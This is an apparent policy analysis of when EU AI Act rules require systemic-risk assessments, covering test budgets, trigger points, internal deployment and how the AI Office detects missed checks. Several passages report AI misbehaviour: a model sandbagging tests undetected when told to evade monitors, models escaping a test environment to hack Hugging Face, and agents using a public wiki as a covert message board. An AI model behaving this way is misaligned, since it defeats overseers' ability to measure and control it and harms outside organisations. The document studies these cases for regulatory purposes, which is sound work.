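How much testers should spend depends on who might misuse the model. The Code's rules on protecting models from theft describe a typical outside threat as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The Code does not require testers to match this group, but the description reasonably fits a serious criminal organisation. Such a group could afford several projects the size of Anthropic's AES work, so a provider that caps each attempt at $10 has not matched its resources.

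Testing every task at that level would be very expensive. For a provider with 100 hacking tasks, ten attempts at each would cost about $10,000 in total at AISI's average price, while spending $100,000 a task would cost $10 million. A sensible compromise is to run the full set on a small budget and spend heavily on a few of the hardest tasks. AISI recommends reporting results at several budgets, because a score that is still rising when the test stops is only a lower limit on what the model can do. The provider can then increase its safety margin to allow for capability it didn't measure.

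Good testers will still miss things. AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and says that methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly from one model or task to another. Testers also make ordinary mistakes. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the test. It also found that the model, when instructed to evade monitors, could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. This does not show that the model would do so unprompted, but it makes a reassuring score harder to trust.

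### Which of the Code's triggers applies

A provider that learns of a surprising result needs to work out what has changed. The model may have a new capability, someone may have discovered one it already had, or the same capability may have become more dangerous because of where and how people use it. The Code deals with each in a different way:

| What has happened | Example | Ground for a new full assessment | Trigger point that could prompt a quick test |
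|---|---|---|---|
| The model has a new capability | M's provider trains it on laboratory procedures | Its capabilities have changed materially | Training compute or development stage |
| Someone has discovered an existing capability | A user finds a prompt that lets M solve much longer hacking challenges | The earlier assessment was materially inaccurate | Time |
| An existing capability has become more dangerous | Electricity companies connect M to their control rooms | M's use, integration or affordances have changed materially | User access or affordances |

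Each change requires a new full assessment only if it materially undermines the provider's reasons for accepting the risks. The old ciphers belong in the second row and would not meet that test.

Extra computing time can fit more than one row. The Code gives it as an example of a change in the model's capabilities or affordances. But if M's testers stopped after two hours and a customer finds that M can do far more in ten, M already had that ability when it was released. The classification affects the deadline. If raising the limit from two hours to ten would undermine the provider's case for M's safety, the provider must finish a new assessment before raising it. If customers get the same effect by linking sessions together, the provider has a "reasonable" time after it finds out.

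Gains from newly discovered methods are the hardest to catch with trigger points. When a user invents a better prompt or scaffold, nothing happens at the provider that would trigger a test tied to training, access or tools. Only a regularly scheduled test could catch the gain, and only if the provider uses the new method. Otherwise the provider has to rely on its monitoring or on the user reporting the method.

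The setting can also become more dangerous without any new tool. The Code's list of risk sources includes the number of users, the balance between attackers and defenders, and the vulnerability of the places a model might affect. Suppose M can exploit a flaw in hospital software, and its provider accepted the risk because hospitals normally repair such flaws within a week. If the software's maker goes out of business and the repairs stop, the provider's reason for accepting the risk no longer holds, even though M's capabilities haven't changed.

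## Do the rules reach a model used only inside the company?

The rules probably cover a model used only inside the company if the company later releases it in the EU. If it never does, coverage is uncertain, and the case for it is weakest when the company uses the model only outside the EU. Even where the rules apply, the European Commission's Code does not require a full assessment by any fixed date before the signatory places the model on the market. Staff can therefore use a model for months before the company has fully assessed it.

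### Why internal use matters for timing

Apollo Research defines internal deployment as making a model available only within the company that developed it. This stage can be long. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). If a company's internal model is six months ahead of its public one and time horizons double every four months, the internal model can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long.

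Companies also use their best models for AI research, including work on the next model. The Code counts the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. If a model speeds up that research, its successor arrives sooner, and capabilities can jump further between checks made at fixed intervals.

Suppose the provider of Model M gives 2,000 employees access to it on 1 June 2027, three months before the release on 1 September. The provider would probably run a lighter-touch evaluation first. But it could finish the full assessment as late as 31 August, and by then M could have spent 13 weeks working on its own successor. Postponing the release until December would also postpone the deadline for the full assessment.

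### The arguments for coverage

The European Commission's guidelines say that a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, and a provider may have to notify the Commission before training is complete. They also say that the systemic-risk duties begin when a model meets the legal conditions, for instance by passing 10^25 FLOP. These rules strongly suggest that a company can have duties before it releases a model.

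The wording of the Code supports this reading. A signatory's Framework must take into account the models it is "developing, making available on the market, and/or using". The signatory may continue to develop or use a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. The Code's glossary defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself. The Model Report must also describe how the signatory has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

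Pistillo also argues from the Act's rules on AI systems. A company that gives its staff a model with an interface and tools has built an AI system. The Act covers a system that a provider puts into service "for own use in the Union". According to recital 97, a provider that puts its own model into such a system has also placed the model on the market. Staff can do little with a model that has no interface, so this argument would cover most internal use in the EU.

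Pistillo also considers a broader argument, that using a model inside the company could count as placing it on the market. Placing on the market means supplying a model "in the course of a commercial activity", and the EU's deforestation regulation defines that phrase to include use in a company's own business. He admits that this reading stretches the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market". It would also leave little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service, which the Act treats as separate events.

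### The arguments against

Article 55 binds providers, and a company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model by placing it on the market. On a plain reading, a company that trains a model and uses it only internally is not its provider. The Act applies to AI systems when they are either placed on the market or put into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market.

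The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". It is more sensible to read this exclusion as covering a model while people are only experimenting with it, and ending when the company's lawyers and engineers rely on it for their daily work, than to read it literally. The literal reading, under which no unreleased model in development would be a general-purpose model, can't be quite right, because a provider would then have nothing to notify before the end of training.

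Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development from the Act until the model or system is on the market or in service. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems built specifically for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development.

A company could argue that a model that only does AI research is exempt under Article 2(6). Pistillo disagrees, drawing on REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which separates scientific research from product-oriented research. Scientific research uses less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study it, but not a leading model that helps build the company's next product.

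A court could also look to the EU's data protection law, whose broad concept of scientific research includes technological development and privately funded work. That might exempt much more than the analogy with chemicals would. But the word "sole" would still be an obstacle for most companies, since a model they also intend to sell has another purpose.

### Recital 97

Recital 97 addresses internal use directly and can be cited on both sides of the question. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, the obligations should apply once a model is on the market. They should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

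However, the recital's next sentence states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The recital then excludes models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping.

The word "always" could mean that the exception for internal processes never applies to a model with systemic risk. The word comes straight after that exception, which supports this reading. The European Commission took the same view in its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers that lists the absence of systemic risk as a third condition for the exception.

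The Commission's 2025 guidelines are less clear because they reflect the first two conditions but omit the third. Their list of what counts as placing a model on the market is not exhaustive, so it does not contradict the earlier answer. A company could still argue that the Commission has changed its position.

A recital can help a court interpret an article, but under the Court of Justice's case law it cannot override one. If Article 55 applies only to a company that has placed a model on the market, the word "always" in a recital cannot extend it to a company that has not. The sentence could then mean only that no exception exempts a model the rules already cover.

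Even without the third condition, the rules would cover much internal use. If M writes and tests the software behind the provider's public chatbot, M is arguably essential to a service. The argument is weaker if M only plans experiments for a product that may appear in two years.

### A model released later and a model never released

The legal position depends mainly on what else the company does with the model:

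| Situation | Do the systemic-risk duties apply during internal use? |
|---|---|
| Another version from the same pre-training run is already on the EU market | Yes, because the Commission treats both as one model |
| The company later releases the model in the EU | Probably |
| The company never releases the model, but its staff in the EU use it | Uncertain, with a stronger case if a product depends on it |
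| The company never releases the model and uses it only outside the EU | Probably not |

The first situation may be common. Suppose M is on sale, and in January 2028 the provider's staff start using M2, a much stronger version from the same run. The provider plans to release M2 in March. M2 is part of M's lifecycle, so even before that release its new abilities could undermine the case for M's safety and require a full assessment within a "reasonable" time. The stricter rule, that the assessment must come before release, applies only when the provider offers M2 to customers.

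A new model is a harder case because its legal status may depend on whether the company later decides to release it. The company might notify the Commission, confirm its Framework, use M internally for a year and then cancel the release. It could then argue that it had never been M's provider. The guidelines' examples do not include a cancelled release. In practice, a company that wants to keep the option to sell in the EU has good reason to follow the rules from the start.

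The last situation leaves the largest gap, since several leading developers are American. The provision on own use applies only to use "in the Union", so a company could avoid it by keeping a model out of its EU offices. Pistillo suggests that the Act might still apply if staff in the EU used the model's research results, because the Act covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU. But that provision concerns systems, not the models to which the duty to assess systemic risk applies.

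By contrast, California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models.

### What a signatory owes before release

On the stronger reading, which covers a model that the company later releases in the EU, several duties apply while the model is still internal:

| Duty | Does it apply before release? |
|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Yes, within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold |
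| Confirm the Framework | Yes, within four weeks of the notification |
| Run lighter-touch evaluations | Yes, at the trigger points in the Framework |
| Find the risks acceptable before going further | Yes, for both development and use |
| Carry out a full assessment | Only if earlier checks call for one, until release approaches |
| Give the AI Office a Model Report | No |
| Update the report every six months | No |

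The fourth duty is the most demanding, and it is hard to reconcile with the fifth. The provider must conclude that M's risks are acceptable before 2,000 employees use the model, but does not yet have to complete the full process for reaching that conclusion. The provider could rely on quick tests and a comparison with its previous model.

Those tests should reflect how the company will use the model. Misuse is probably a smaller risk among employees than among the public, because there are fewer of them and the company knows who they are. Loss of control may be a larger risk, because an internal model may have weaker safeguards than the public version, access to the company's own code, and permission to run for days without a person checking its work. A provider that only reran the hacking and biology tests it uses for public releases would miss much of that risk.

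### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The Commission's enforcement powers began 12 days later.

OpenAI could argue that Article 2(8) excludes testing before release. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that term for planned trials outside the laboratory, which does not fit an escape well. A stronger objection is that at least one of the models may already have been on the market. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) identifies that model as Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling a version of Sol in the EU, its tests of Sol did not come before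 release, so the exclusion would not apply to them.

The result could differ for a model with no released version. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Release would be an odd basis for a safety rule, because the harm to Hugging Face would have been the same whether or not OpenAI had begun selling the model.

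Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act as rapporteur, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog. However, Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that a Commission official said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of recent incidents before they became public. Bastians and Herbosch also write that OpenAI told the AI Office. Benifei's complaint may be fair for Parliament and the public, but it does not seem true of the Commission.

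An informal conversation is still weaker than a formal report, which has a deadline and required contents. In the separate "RubyGems" case, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

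The Commission is now investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to testing at all, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. If the companies argue in court that it does not, the judges may have to decide how far the Act covers a model before its release.

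An earlier full assessment might not have prevented the break-in, because the models escaped during an evaluation, and a full assessment consists largely of evaluations. OpenAI needed to check its test environment before it ran the tests. The Code's rule on acceptable risk could require such a check, since testing is part of development.

### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that they had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms, are withholding their methods and see no immediate threat to the public.

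Unlike the break-in, this case involves a new capability but no incident. A model that can find such weaknesses should prompt a closer look at the risk of cyber offence. If the companies plan to release these models in the EU, they should already have notified the Commission and run lighter-touch evaluations, and they may keep using the models only if they find the risks acceptable.

The Code does not require a signatory to tell the AI Office whenever an unreleased model shows a dangerous ability. The Model Report is due only at release, and the incident deadlines apply only after serious harm. The AI Office might learn of the ability earlier through the Framework, which forecasts when the company will have a model that passes the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. If an unreleased model passed that tier, the forecast would be out of date. The company would arguably have to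 revise the Framework, and the new version would be due at the AI Office within five business days. The only change could be a new date range.

Telling one government first can be reasonable, because each person who knows about an unrepaired weakness makes a leak more likely. But European banks and hospitals use the same internet, and their governments also need time to replace vulnerable systems. Requiring companies to tell the AI Office in confidence that a model had reached a new tier, without the technical details, would reduce this conflict.

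### Proposals for closing the gap

The most direct proposal is to require a full assessment before significant internal use. This would replace the lighter evaluation that METR's sample Framework already includes before a model runs significant internal operations. The requirement would have the greatest effect on models that a company never releases, since they might otherwise never get a full assessment.

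It would also burden the provider. To open M to employees on 1 June, the provider would have to start a 20-business-day round of tests by 4 May, about a week after the end of pre-training. Most of M's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would still be to come, so the results would soon be out of date. If the provider waited until M was finished, it would lose a month of internal use that a competitor outside the rules could keep. The word "significant" would also need a definition, because a company could move from 30 users to 2,000 in small steps or describe ordinary work as research.

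annawang's proposed **waiting period**, during which a company may use a new version only for safety tests, would avoid some of these problems. Ten days is short enough to repeat for each major version, and the auditor can check exactly which version the company tested. But an exception for safety tests would have left OpenAI free to run an evaluation like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in, so the company would also need to show that its test environment was secure.

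METR favours risk reports on internal use. Such a report could describe what the company's strongest internal models can do, what access they have and how staff supervise them. The company would write it on a regular schedule, whether or not it planned a release. SB 53 already requires large developers to send California summaries of their internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, so a European version need not add much work.

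The main weakness of such reports is their timing. If a company reported every three months, a model it began using the day after one report would not appear until the next. The company could avoid this by also sending a short notice whenever it gave a clearly stronger model to a large part of its staff. Companies may also object that descriptions of their unreleased models would be valuable to competitors and spies, and this objection becomes stronger as the reports become more useful to the AI Office.

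If any of the three proposals becomes part of the Code, a company that is not a model's provider under the Act could refuse to apply it to that model, because the Code is a way to comply with Article 55, which applies to providers. Only an amendment to the Act would clearly cover a model that a company never releases. In the meantime, the Commission could restore, in its guidelines, the third condition from its 2024 answers. Companies would then know that the Commission considers the exception for internal processes closed to models with systemic risk, although the Court of Justice could still disagree.

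## Can the AI Office tell when an assessment was late or missed?

The AI Office can tell when a signatory releases a new model without a Model Report, because the launch is public. It usually won't know if a provider skipped a quick test during training, or wrongly decided that an update was too small to matter, unless it asks for the provider's internal records or an employee comes forward.

### What reaches the AI Office

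Five kinds of record help to establish when a provider did its checks:

| Record | What it shows about timing |
|---|---|
| Notification | When the provider told the Commission that the model would pass the compute threshold |
| Framework and its changelog | Which trigger points the provider chose, and when it changed them |
| Model Reports, with version numbers and dates | When the provider justified the risks, and for which version |
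| Serious incident reports | When the incident happened and when the provider reported it |
| Internal records | When the provider trained, tested and changed the model |

The provider must send the first four without being asked, but hands over internal records only on request. These include signatories' records of their key decisions and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, technical documentation detailing how the provider developed the model.

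The AI Office receives Model M's notification on 25 January 2027 and its Model Report on 1 September. Every check during M's development falls within the seven months between them. In that time, the AI Office receives the Framework by 1 March and then nothing more unless the provider changes the Framework, has a serious incident or answers a question.

### Which missed steps leave a trace

| Missed or late step | Could the AI Office notice without internal records? |
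|---|---|
| New model released without a Model Report | Yes |
| Six-month update not sent | Yes, but an exception might apply |
| Full assessment finished after release | Seldom |
| Serious incident reported late | Only if it learns when the provider found out |
| Lighter-touch evaluation never run | No |
| Change wrongly judged immaterial | No, unless users notice a difference |

Even when a provider releases a model without a new report, the AI Office may not be able to tell whether an assessment was missed, because the existing report may still cover a modest update such as M1.1. The Office would have to ask which pre-training run M1.1 came from and what had changed.

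A skipped test during training is harder to notice, but the AI Office could find it afterwards. Suppose M's provider promised in its Framework to test at every doubling of training compute. At a steady pace, M passes 4 × 10^25 FLOP on about 19 March 2027. If the provider doesn't test M then, nobody outside the company would notice. The AI Office could later ask for the log of M's training compute and the dates of all the tests, and compare them. If the next test took place on 26 April, at the end of pre-training, it was more than five weeks late. The AI Office couldn't make this comparison if the provider had promised only to test "at suitable stages of training", because it would have no date to check.

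A missed assessment is even harder to detect when the provider judged the change immaterial, because the dispute is then about the provider's judgement. The AI Office could ask for a list of every change since the last Model Report and the reason each one needed no full assessment. But a provider that never considered the question has no reasons on file. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, but few would notice that M could now solve 14-hour hacking challenges instead of nine-hour ones.

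For incidents, the difficulty is establishing when the provider became aware. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI publicly confirmed on 5 September 2026 that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but its spokesman would not say when it had arrived. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks. The AI Office knows the date of the report and can ask OpenAI when it learned of the incident, but the public can't check whether the report was late.

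### What the Commission can demand

The power to request information is the most useful one for checking whether an assessment was late or missed. *Article 91* lets the European Commission request a provider's documentation and anything else it needs to judge compliance, which should include training logs and test records. Each request must set a deadline.

The AI Office can also test a model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this, after consulting the AI Board, when the provider's information is not enough or when the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Rules on how these evaluations work entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing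 Act*. The law firm CMS noted that under the draft rules, access could extend to the model's parameters and the servers that run it.

Such a test shows what a model can do now, so it can't establish whether the provider tested the model in March 2027. But if M proved far more capable than its Model Report described, the AI Office would have good reason to ask when the provider last tested it.

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request three kinds of measure:

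- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU
- safeguards, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model

The first kind does not mention Article 55, which contains the duty to assess systemic risk. On a plain reading, therefore, it can't be used to order a provider to carry out a missed assessment. The Commission would have to either evaluate the model first and find cause for serious concern, or rely on the threat of a fine.

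The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. To impose a fine under *Article 101*, the European Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it must let the provider respond to its preliminary findings. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

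The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act, but not simply for departing from the voluntary Code. To fine M's provider over the skipped test in March, it would have to show that the provider breached Article 55, and one missed test among many might not be enough. A cover-up may be easier to punish, because the Commission can also fine a provider for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request, or for refusing access to a model.

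### How the Commission has used its powers

The European Commission prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which the AI Office and a provider discuss the provider's practices. The AI Office may use its formal powers if these talks are not sufficient.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Other reports give later dates because the Commission confirmed the requests in stages. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. On 1 September, the Commission said it had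 sent requests to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

Fewer than 30 companies had to answer questions about systemic risk. Euractiv links the figure of 30 to requests about copyright, and only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety. Virkkunen said the safety questions covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. She also said the Commission had not written to every provider, because it was already in close contact with some.

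The Commission then turned to the summer's security incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face:

| Date in 2026 | Development |
|---|---|
| 10 September | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has access to Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra and is testing both |
| 11 September | A Commission spokesman says that it could recall models in extreme cases |
| October | The Commission sends OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about the incidents |
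| November | News emerges that it has asked both companies for more details |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January |

Cornelißen gives the September dates. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked in November how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

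Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission takes that view, the case would also test whether it can punish an inadequate pre-release assessment.

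These cases began with incidents that were already public or that the companies had disclosed, so they are weak evidence that the AI Office could discover a missed assessment when nothing has visibly gone wrong.

### Staff and tip-offs

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports a slightly higher figure from Virkkunen, who told a member of the European Parliament that the AI safety unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds. The whole office had more than 140.

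If the rules cover ten providers and each sends four Model Reports or updates a year, 36 people have 40 reports to read, besides everything else they do. That is manageable if they only check that the reports arrive and make sense. It leaves little time to compare training logs with test dates for every model. Pour Demain, a think tank, called the AI Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

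A small office depends heavily on reports from people who already know that something is wrong. Mätzler writes that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build products on other providers' models. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

The whistleblower tool is probably the best way to learn of a skipped test, because the engineers who should have run the test know they didn't. A company that builds on M is more likely to notice a change the provider judged immaterial. For example, a bank might find that its M-based assistant had started following instructions it used to refuse.

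### Proposals for seeing models earlier

Some proposals would let outsiders watch a provider's work as it happens. The AI Office has prepared a workshop on "embedded" evaluations of models with systemic risk, according to the workshop's registration form (European Commission, *European AI Office workshop on embedded evaluations of GPAI models*). In an embedded evaluation, outside experts work within the company, typically for longer and with more access than testers who receive a model shortly before launch. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026).

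An outsider working inside M's provider could see on 19 March 2027 that the model had passed a trigger point and that nobody had tested it. Before an update reached customers, they could also ask why the provider considered it immaterial. At present, the company decides whether to allow such access. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, and that days later its chief executive committed the company to embedded outside evaluators.

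An obvious objection is that embedded staff would learn about training methods and unreleased products that competitors would pay a lot to know about. Strict secrecy rules would help. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reported that the draft rules for the Commission's own evaluations already required appointed experts to remain independent and protect sensitive information. But secrecy also makes it harder for the public to judge whether the supervisors are doing their job.

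An embedded team would also add a security risk, because a thief could bribe or hack anyone with access to a model's parameters. Internal results can be sensitive too, as with the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026. But the team could do much of its work without access to the parameters. To check whether a test happened on time, it needs the schedule and the results.

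Staffing may be the hardest objection to answer, since two people at each of ten providers would take up 20 of the evaluation unit's 36 staff. Many of the laboratories are in the United States, and Articles 91 to 93 do not give the Commission a right to station staff in a company's offices. Hungary's proposal would therefore need either the companies' consent or new legislation. People who spend years inside one company may also come to share its view of which risks are acceptable.

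Martino Lena doubts that access alone is enough, because many safety decisions look technical but are judgement calls. In its tests of GPT-6 Astra, for instance, OpenAI counted refusals as successes so a refusal could not hide an ability. This was cautious, but another provider might do the opposite. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's lifecycle where such choices arise, and that providers explain what they decided at each one. If the list included deciding whether an update needs a full assessment, a provider would at least have to write down its answer.

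In the open letter that Uuk describes, Pour Demain and two other groups call on the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about compute use and evaluation results. The EU could start modestly with a dated log. Each time M reached a trigger point, the provider would record the date, the training compute so far, the tests it ran and a hash of the exact version it tested. The provider would send the log to the AI Office every month. This would take far fewer staff than an embedded team. The AI Office could then spot a missing test within weeks, but it would still need to examine the tests to judge their quality.
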